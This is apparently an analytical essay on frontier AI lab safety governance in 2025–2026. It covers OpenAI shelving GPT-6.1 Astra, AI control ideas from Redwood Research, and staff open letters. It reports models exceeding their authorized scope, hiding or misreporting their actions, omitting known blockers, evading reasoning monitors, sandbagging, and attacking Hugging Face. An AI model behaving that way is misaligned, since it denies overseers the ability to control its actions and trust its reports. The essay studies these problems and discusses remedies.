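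The two failures are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports honestly, its user can find out and undo the damage, but if it hides what it did, the user has to check all of its work, which defeats the purpose of handing over the task. The improvement and the failure may also share a cause, since training a model to finish long jobs unaided can teach it to avoid stopping to ask. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had listed "staying within its authorized scope" among the ways GPT-6 Astra improved on older models.

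Shelving GPT-6.1 did OpenAI limited harm. The company published the system card for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If the model launched the same day, OpenAI's new top model arrived about two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. Customers already had something new, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI also lost part of what it had spent on training GPT-6.1, unless it used that work in GPT-6.2.

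### Whether the safety team stopped it

Jain's reasons were alignment test results, as one would expect if her team's findings decided the matter. The launch was already planned for a particular month, and a competitive company normally wants its best agent on sale. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it, which makes a publicity exercise less likely, although companies do sometimes brief newspapers in advance.

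But her team was pushing in a direction OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. Pachocki had written earlier in September that the company would hold back scaling when necessary, and Altman had publicly supported pacing. The same day as the news, OpenAI published its proposal that labs be required to document safety before continuing frontier training. Launching a model that had just failed the company's own tests would have been awkward. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to launch it, because a business that hands an agent a day's work doesn't want it to wander into other systems and then misreport what it did.

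The episode shows that the safety team had real influence, but it is weak evidence that the team had a veto. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership made the final decision, and no known account describes Jain overruling anyone. The evidence would be convincing if the safety team had blocked a model that Altman badly wanted to release while a rival's better model was already on the market. GPT-6.1 was an easier case. It still matters that someone ran the tests before launch and that leaders acted on a result they could have explained away.

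### A bar that outsiders can see

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released instead, makes the decision harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which quotes and summarises the model's safety findings, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem under the name "blocker deception".

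Seven weeks after shelving one model partly because it reported its actions less truthfully than its predecessor, OpenAI released another with a weakness in much the same area. That may have been reasonable, since the two findings come from different measures and the second decline could have been far smaller. But "the bar" is a definite standard only if it has a number, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI lowered it.

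OpenAI has a reason to keep some flexibility, because a fixed score could be too strict for a weak model and too lax for a strong one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, as saying that requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". The company could allow for this variation by publishing the pass mark for each model before testing begins. It could still withhold the questions, as Google DeepMind does, since developers might train on them.

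Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also miss an increase in total harm. If each model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, but customers give the new one ten times as many tasks, the score stays the same while the number of incidents rises tenfold. A more capable model can also do more damage in each incident. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge greater with every generation.

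He has some evidence for the first part. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to try. Even a safety team with a full veto would approve a dangerous model that behaved well only while the team was watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour.

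Outside assessors could check how a company applies its own standard. On 16 November, the day before it published the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for on-site work, resolving disputes and publishing results. These give the assessors power to test and to publish findings, but not to delay a launch. The agreements also probably came too late to affect GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

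### A budget that managers can't take back

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a safety team without enough power. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

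Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it ended the team because it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Altman replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do, but neither statement explained why the team hadn't received the computing power.

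Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team would have received less computing power than the 20% figure suggested. The 20% applied to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not to what it would buy later. Call that amount 100 units, and suppose that OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that (the growth rate is invented). Over four years it would use 4,000 units. The team would get 0.5% of that if the promise meant 20 units in total, or 2% if it meant 20 units every year.

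A better promise would be a share of the lab's current computing power, recalculated every few months, which the safety team's head could use without asking the people who run product training. An independent director could confirm the figure each quarter. The team would also need priority in the queue, so that it gets the computing power in time to test a model before launch.

OpenAI's 2026 monitoring rule comes closer to this than the Superalignment promise did. The rule requires monitoring whenever the most capable models run with tools, so the monitoring budget grows automatically with the use of those models, and the safety team doesn't have to argue for each chip. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems after the Hugging Face attack, it also put safety and alignment work first in line. But open-ended research like Superalignment's still has no guaranteed budget, because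 no training run has to wait for it.

### Who can reorganise the safety team

OpenAI has changed its safety teams and their leaders often:

| Date | Change | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, the first head of preparedness, moved to research on reasoning | He would continue to work on AI safety in the new role |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closed as its leader, Miles Brundage, left | It supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry |
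| April 2025 | News emerged that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over preparedness, had stepped away from it | The Safety Advisory Group now governed this work |
| February 2026 | The mission alignment team closed | Routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |

OpenAI's preparedness team measures the dangerous capabilities that release decisions depend on, so changes in its leadership matter most here. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of the team at a salary of $555,000 and warned that the job would be stressful. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role in February 2026.

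OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team, which Platformer reported and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* picked up, attracted more attention than its practical importance deserved. The team had only six or seven members, who promoted OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company, and it had no role in approving models. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. According to Axios, he had left the company by August, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

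Each explanation is plausible on its own. Companies that grow this fast do reorganise, and someone who moves to another team may take good habits along. A safety team can also still have influence after turnover. OpenAI acted on its safety tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 within about two months of these departures becoming known. But the pattern still does harm, because a new head has to learn which test results are alarming and has less standing to tell the chief executive to wait. Everyone on the team also learns that management can close or merge the team at any time without having to say that it disagreed with their advice.

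US rules for large banks address a similar problem by requiring the chief risk officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The bank must also set the officer's pay so that it doesn't discourage an honest assessment of risk. A frontier lab could adopt the same arrangement and also require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal or transfer of the head of safety. OpenAI's board already has such a committee. In any case, the head of safety should not report to product management, because a manager whose bonus depends on launching on time shouldn't decide whether the safety tests were adequate.

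### Time to test

Testing is easy to shorten because the launch date is usually set first. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A company spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

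The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test new models, though some had been given six months with GPT-4. It also reported that some tests were run on earlier versions of a model rather than the one released. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 that month, also noted that it had done so in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied to the newspaper that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. When it revised its framework that month, it again defended automated testing, saying that tests had to keep up because models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It promised to continue slower, expert-led investigations alongside the automated tests.

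Automation helps testers find rare behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its staff's use, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an older one. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of that size has a 99.5% chance of catching it. If it does so in one task out of 100,000, the chance falls to about 42%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

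People still have to interpret the results. If a monitor flags 1% of those tasks and an expert needs ten minutes to read each one (both figures are invented), the reading takes 90 hours. Finding out why the model misbehaved takes longer, and so does fixing it and checking that the fix worked. A team that gets one week can run many tests and still have no time to act on what it finds. A minimum testing period would protect the team, provided the period starts when the testers receive the final version and restarts if the developers change the model substantially.

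### Before colleagues start using the model

A safety team that controls only the public launch steps in too late, because models can do damage before then, as they did at Hugging Face. A model also becomes harder to withdraw once hundreds of engineers rely on it to write code, because taking it away slows the whole company and the safety team has to argue with its own colleagues.

Internal use also tends to begin without a formal decision, because a new model can spread from one research group to the next without the date, announcement and signature that a public release has. OpenAI's blocking evaluation adds a decision at the start of internal use, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests. The safety team needs to control the technical permission to run the model, so that other staff can't start early by mistake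 or on purpose.

As GPT-6.1 Astra shows, deciding not to sell a model doesn't by itself stop a company from using it. Jain told reporters that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". By that standard, a model too deceptive for customers shouldn't work unsupervised on OpenAI's own code.

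## Staying and doing safety work without formal power

Most worried employees can't block a release, and at some companies even the safety staff have little say. Worried employees can still make a model less dangerous if they find useful work that nobody bothers to stop. *Ten people on the inside* (Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes what a small group could do in a company that mostly doesn't share its concerns.

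### Ten worried people in an indifferent company

Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. In his scenario, ten employees of an AI company are very worried about misalignment. The company is in a hurry. It occasionally talks about AI risks but doesn't take misalignment seriously, least of all the danger of "schemers", models that pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own goals. A very cautious developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its models escape in their first year of use. Shlegeris doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to that standard, so he wants researchers to plan for careless companies too.

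The ten can't give orders, but in the company he imagines, people who take the initiative can build more or less what they want. He thinks they could produce concrete evidence of risk, which might persuade managers to do more about it. They could also add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape or cause other serious trouble, and do alignment research aimed at a model that people can trust with important work.

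Shlegeris concentrates on safeguards. Because the ten have so little influence, the company must find it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their safeguards therefore have to require few resources and cause colleagues very little trouble, or colleagues will get the safeguards removed. The work inside the group can be as complicated as necessary. For example, engineers would barely notice if the ten checked records of what the company's AI agents did the day before, but a rule that every engineer needs the group's approval before starting an agent probably wouldn't last long.

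If the company is one of several equally advanced ones, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave published research to people elsewhere. If it is clearly in the lead, more careful companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety techniques that it could adopt.

### What 3%, 1% or 0.3% would buy

If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten people might expect 1% of its computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3%, after a commenter persuaded him that managers can see other reasons to fund some safety work, such as monitoring how staff use models. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He thinks safety research needs less computing power than building stronger models, and that the company will consider it less useful, since otherwise its other researchers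 would already be doing it.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, including $1 billion to run AI agents for its own staff. Monitoring all those agents would cost $200 million a year at the 20% overhead OpenAI estimates for its own monitoring.

| Share of computing power | Budget per year | Agent work the ten could monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300 million | All of it, with $100 million left for research |
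| 1% | $100 million | Half |
| 0.3% | $30 million | 15% |

Monitoring 15% of the work is still useful if the group picks sessions at random. If a model misbehaves in ten sessions, the group has an 80% chance of checking at least one of them, though it would probably miss a single disastrous act. If the group could build a monitor that cost a tenth as much, it could check all the work for $20 million, which even the smallest budget would cover. Shah doesn't think the disagreement over percentages matters much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

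The 3% figure looks optimistic. Another commenter thought it was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which reportedly got less than it was promised even though it had famous leaders and a public commitment. Ten people in an indifferent company would have neither advantage.

### Whether colleagues would notice

Shah's main objection is that the ten insiders could do "approximately zero useful things" without affecting everyone else's work. Even asking another team for information takes up its time. He made a partial exception for monitoring internal use after the fact, especially if the group also produced analysis that the company wanted. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, which has unusually complicated production systems, whereas the ten would mostly deal with internal use. Shah accepted that Google might be influencing his view of how badly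 information flows in large companies, but he bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him.

Shah explained the difficulty more fully in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Google has to produce one set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. Shah said the company does care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, so people who want one should treat the company as apathetic rather than hostile. He advised them to spell out exactly what the company needs to do and why nothing else will suffer. Filters outside the model are much easier to change than the model itself. His own team has plenty of ideas and mainly needs engineers to get the obvious ones working in the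 product.

Other replies to Shlegeris described ways the company could shut the ten out. Managers might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI does most of the work, a few trusted people could run the most dangerous project in secret. Safeguards that take few resources may also fail against stronger models, because a model good at hacking can attack the monitor.

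Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about this approach. In a later Redwood Research post, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thinks that a few people using techniques that require little sacrifice from a company could be an important source of safety, but he now puts more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that years of looking at the problem from a company's perspective led him to focus too much on what people can do with little influence.

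Valuable employees could win more safety concessions by threatening to quit, even implicitly. They can ask for the changes that improve safety most relative to the burden on the company, and as insiders they can check that the company makes them. This works less well if the staff who complain haven't thought much about safety, since the company will then do whatever placates them with the least effort.

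### Asking before joining

Candidates can bargain before they start. A lab cares far more about someone's opinion once it has offered them a job. The candidate can say that the decision would be easy if the lab had, for example, a better-staffed alignment team or a policy protecting whistleblowers. Candidates who decline can give their reasons to the recruiter, who will have to explain the loss to a manager. An anonymous lab employee who recommends these tactics has seen people with offers win concessions but gives no details.

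A reputation for safety helps labs recruit. When the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of safety concerns among AI professionals. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, went to work there.

The lab that most needs to change has the least reason to listen to a safety researcher, because it doesn't much mind losing one. An engineer who could make its models more capable has more leverage, but only by being willing to do work that may increase the danger. Both kinds of job candidates lose leverage when they sign, so it is safer to ask for something the lab can do before the start date, such as publishing a policy, than for a promise of future computing power.

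### Which jobs are worth taking

Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that joining a frontier lab out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. The nonprofit's guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, separates jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk from the great majority, which mainly help the company succeed. It advises people to avoid the second kind, including sales, fundraising and model research, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about them.

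Some jobs are useful even at an irresponsible company. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model helps everyone, whoever owns it, whereas improving the company's public relations does not. 80,000 Hours also warns applicants that companies may steer them into a different role, because it has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reduction jobs to try out for other work.

Advisers disagree about which company to choose. 80,000 Hours generally prefers one that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. Shlegeris thinks an extra person contributes most where almost nobody is doing this work, and he usually advises safety staff against leaving such places. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would put reasonable safeguards in place anyway. Nanda wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but thinks only some people would achieve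 much at a lab that is indifferent to safety. They need to know how to get things done in a large organisation, work comfortably with people they disagree with, and keep their own opinions. Nanda finds it hard to keep his own opinions in that setting, and advises anyone who is no better at it to avoid such labs.

### The case against staying

The ten could do more harm than good even if all their safeguards worked. A company that employs respected safety researchers can point to them when a regulator, customer or recruit asks whether it is careful, even if it ignores their advice. If a reputation for safety attracts talent, as Fortune reported of Anthropic, some of that talent will make the models more capable.

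Safety work can also speed up a company's product development. Customers want a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on its work, so progress on alignment also makes the model easier to sell. Shlegeris's two constraints make this problem worse. An indifferent company will tolerate safety work that takes few resources and annoys nobody, and it will welcome work that improves the product. It won't let the ten insiders slow it down, even though safety may require a delay more than anything else.

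Staff may also stop seeing the danger clearly. Most of them own shares in the company, including people who assess its risks. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues for paying these assessors in cash so that they don't stand to lose a lot of money by finding a model unsafe. Cash wouldn't protect them from their colleagues' influence. 80,000 Hours points out that people who work at a company tend to believe in its decisions, so a newcomer who listens only to them will get a biased picture.

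The argument for staying also has no natural stopping point, because it can get stronger as a company becomes more reckless. If other safety staff leave, each person who remains is scarcer and, on Shlegeris's reasoning, more valuable. Managers who know their safety staff think this way can ignore them without fear of losing them. These staff could instead work for a government institute or an independent evaluator such as METR, where they would do less to help a lab race.

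### What the defenders reply

Ten people among 1,000 probably don't add much to a company's speed or reputation, but they could do most of the work to contain its models. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without them, and the ten can cut whatever risk it poses by a twentieth. Staying then reduces the danger unless their presence raises the risk, before that cut, above about 10.5%. Nobody has measured how much such a group adds to the risk or reduces it. The case for staying seems stronger for an unknown engineer at a company that would race anyway than for a famous researcher whose name reassures regulators.

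Defenders of staying can also argue that outside research does little until someone inside a lab uses it. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" determining what is done technically to make AI systems safe. He leads such a team, so he is well placed to judge but also has an interest in believing this.

The replies about pay are less convincing. Some Anthropic employees say that their shares hardly affect their judgement, but people with an unconscious bias would say the same. Giving up shares would remove the largest sum at stake, though not the fear of losing a good salary or annoying colleagues. But an employee who would lose money from a delay may find it easier to persuade colleagues in the same position.

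80,000 Hours advises staff to keep savings and friends outside the company and to ask themselves constantly whether they could still leave. Staff could also write down, before they start, which events would make them quit, and give the list to someone who doesn't work there. The list would set a limit on the argument for staying, which otherwise has none.

### What staff without authority have changed

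The clearest reported case comes from 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which says OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, both publicly and privately, and prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments". It doesn't list the commitments, so it is hard to judge what OpenAI gave up or whether the commitments lasted.

At Google DeepMind, safety staff have influenced technical decisions mainly by being useful and trusted. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Shah had been very influential this way. He wants the safety team to call out scaremongering as readily as real danger, so that managers listen when it raises an alarm. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others support them by testing techniques and writing working code. Managers can accept working code more easily than a request to build something. Nanda said that when Gemini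 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking ability, it strongly motivated people to prepare safeguards before a model became dangerous.

The same people have brought outside research into the company. Shah said Redwood's control work was probably the most useful, especially its distinction between models that developers can trust not to scheme and models they can't. It influenced how he thinks about testing whether monitoring works, and he expects Google DeepMind to rely on similar arguments to show that Gemini is safe for internal use. The company had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's work changed the method.

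Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that technical staff can influence larger decisions. As Wiblin relayed her view to Nanda, many join a lab hoping to do so but spend their time on research and often lack the skills to build support inside a big organisation. Nanda saw some truth in this. The Google DeepMind cases fit Barnes's view, since they concern tests and safeguards, and none of the people involved has described making the company delay a model. Worried staff may have had a larger effect at OpenAI, if Freedman is right that the August pause kept more researchers from leaving.

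## Organising staff across companies

Safety staff at a single lab have changed tests and safeguards, but there is little sign that they can delay a model on their own. A larger group can ask for more, and if it includes people at rival labs, it also weakens the usual excuse for continuing, which is that other labs won't stop.

### Why researchers are hard to replace

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the people who build AI models may have more power over them than chief executives do. An accomplished technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but a lab still can't train replacements quickly. In early 2025, standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more.

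Researchers can also easily leave to join a rival or start a company. Their threats to leave have worked before. Fortune (2023) concluded that the prospect of a brain drain ended OpenAI's board crisis. Researchers often know before their managers do which safeguards would work and which would backfire.

The Brookings commentary also says that probably no employee can stop a release alone, that the company's leaders control the budget, and that when someone resigns in protest, a person with similar ideas often takes the job. It suggests that staff ask for permanent powers, such as an elected seat on the board or a works council that executives must consult. Anthropic's employees already have a small version of this, since they may get a vote on one of the directors the trust chooses.

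### What weakens their position

Most lab employees own shares, so a protest that delays a product can cost them money. Equity can also encourage organising. At OpenAI in 2023, a pending share sale gave staff a financial reason to act together, but in support of the chief executive.

Employees can also lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and more in the following days. *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, published by In These Times, calls the tech workforce "increasingly precarious". US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is much less clear that it protects people who object to a customer or a product. It also excludes most managers. A researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor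 or leave the country.

A newer weakness of staff organising is that AI does a growing share of the work. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work, so people did about 24% of the total. If a tenth of the research staff walked out and the agents carried on without them, OpenAI would lose about 2.4% of its research work. If the agents needed those people to direct them, it would lose the full 10%. Agents will probably need less direction over time, so researchers who want to use their bargaining power have a reason to use it soon.

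### What to settle before collecting names

The organisers of a joint letter first have to choose whom to address. They can ask a chief executive to do something within that person's power, such as turning down a contract, or ask a government for rules that bind every lab. A letter to a government is easier to sign because it doesn't accuse the signers' own bosses of anything, but for the same reason it gives those bosses less to respond to.

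Each extra demand reduces the number of people willing to sign. If 80% of sympathetic employees accept each of three demands, and their opinions on them are unrelated, only 51% will accept all three. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, one group of tech workers wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Someone who opposed autonomous weapons but supported immigration enforcement couldn't easily sign that. A narrow demand can still be strong. "Do not renew this contract" is about as narrow as a demand can be, but a company that agrees to it loses money.

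Signers' names are more persuasive than a count of signers, especially when they include people a lab most needs to keep. But some employees will sign only anonymously, as several current OpenAI staff did in the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn*. Organisers can accept both named and anonymous signers, provided that they check every signer's employment and that readers trust them to do it. In 2023 a public letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI models briefly listed people who had never signed it, which made it easier to criticise. Organisers can also protect early signers by promising to publish nothing until, say, 200 people have joined, since a manager can punish one critic much more easily than 200.

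The last choice is whether to invite executives. Their names attract press coverage and reassure nervous staff, but their involvement makes it awkward to ask for anything they would refuse.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest of these efforts at the frontier labs, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It argues in two short paragraphs that AI may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. In one sentence, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international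 coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted only the option of a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the number of signatures to the wording. People could support creating a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it, and the text never specifies how bad the danger might be. Some signers had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

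On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. The count reached 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarised that summer's letters. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening:

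| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high for Google DeepMind, because some of the signers work elsewhere in Google. The shares also understate support among senior people. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed. OpenAI's signers included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

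Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves AI. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta was divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

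### How Washington and the labs responded

The letter had asked Washington to support an international effort, but by mid-September neither of the two governments that mattered most, those of the US and China, had welcomed the idea. The Trump administration gave its clearest answer that month, after Amodei had adopted the letter's phrase for his own plan. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that warnings about AI were exaggerated. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium, saying that China would catch up, and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

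The companies did more. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work three weeks after the letter, Amodei accepted outside evaluators in September, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. But the Hugging Face attack gave both companies a strong reason to act even without the letter. The letter may have made acting easier, since a chief executive who feared losing ambitious researchers during a slowdown now had a list of senior researchers who said they might want one.

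### Whether executives can petition themselves

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, likewise told Altman and Amodei to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

The prisoner's dilemma is a partial defence, since a lab that stops alone may only lose ground. But the letter asked its executive signers for no commitment that they could break. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, which suggests that OpenAI's management saw it as closer to a joint statement than a complaint. The company's other commitments that summer also show how little the endorsement bound it. Willison notes that OpenAI later joined a letter from 235 companies defending open-weight models,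 which anyone can download and run. An agreement to slow down would have the most trouble covering those models.

A letter that executives sign can still help the staff later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. An Anthropic or OpenAI employee who objects to a rushed launch can now quote the company's own endorsement. The endorsement is useful only if someone later makes a specific demand, because the letter doesn't include one.

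### Maven: a protest that worked for seven years

Staff at Google and OpenAI have also written letters opposing company decisions. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. About 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

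In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The protest therefore changed both a contract and a policy. Google gave up little immediate revenue, since the contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, or an hour of Alphabet's revenue that year, but it had hoped for much larger deals to follow. The Pentagon still got its system, because Palantir reportedly took over the work.

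Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Employees had won that promise, but management could withdraw it at any time and gave them no vote on the change.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

A year after that reversal, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and negotiating with Google and OpenAI as possible replacements. On 26 February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff published an open letter asking their leaders to refuse as well. The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, which they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted by Axios.

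This was a sensible use of a cross-company letter. A lab that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival, but if staff at every possible supplier object, each lab has less reason to expect the others to take it. The organisers verified signatures and let people stay anonymous. The letter grew from about 200 names to nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at nearly 1,000. That was about 0.5% of the two companies' combined workforce, a tenth of the share who signed over Maven, though most of Alphabet's staff don't work on AI.

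The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to ask for some limits, but it didn't produce the joint refusal it called for. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described how the company hoped to enforce them, for example by keeping its models in the cloud and out of weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track their use. But Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he made such statements, according to an account in The Atlantic that Hvylya relayed. OpenAI announced its deal soon afterwards.

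Google took longer to reach the same result. More than 100 of its AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, The Decoder reported. In April more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work because they would have no way of knowing how the Pentagon used the models. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, but Google still signed the deal.

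| Letter | Addressed to | Main request | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Google's chief executive | Cancel one contract and ban work on weapons | Let the contract lapse and adopted a ban, dropped in 2025 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse two military uses together | Both signed Pentagon deals |
| Google staff, April 2026 | Google's chief executive | Refuse all classified military work | Signed the deal |
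| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government | Help build tools for a slowdown | Trump dismissed calls to slow down |

Staff had a stronger position in 2018, when they asked Google to give up a small contract and the government didn't threaten the company for leaving. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing, so Google and OpenAI could see that they might lose far more than one deal if they refused too. The signers also didn't publicly say what they would do if they were ignored. The companies had little reason to expect 1,000 resignations, and no mass resignation followed.

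### The donation that OpenAI's president dropped

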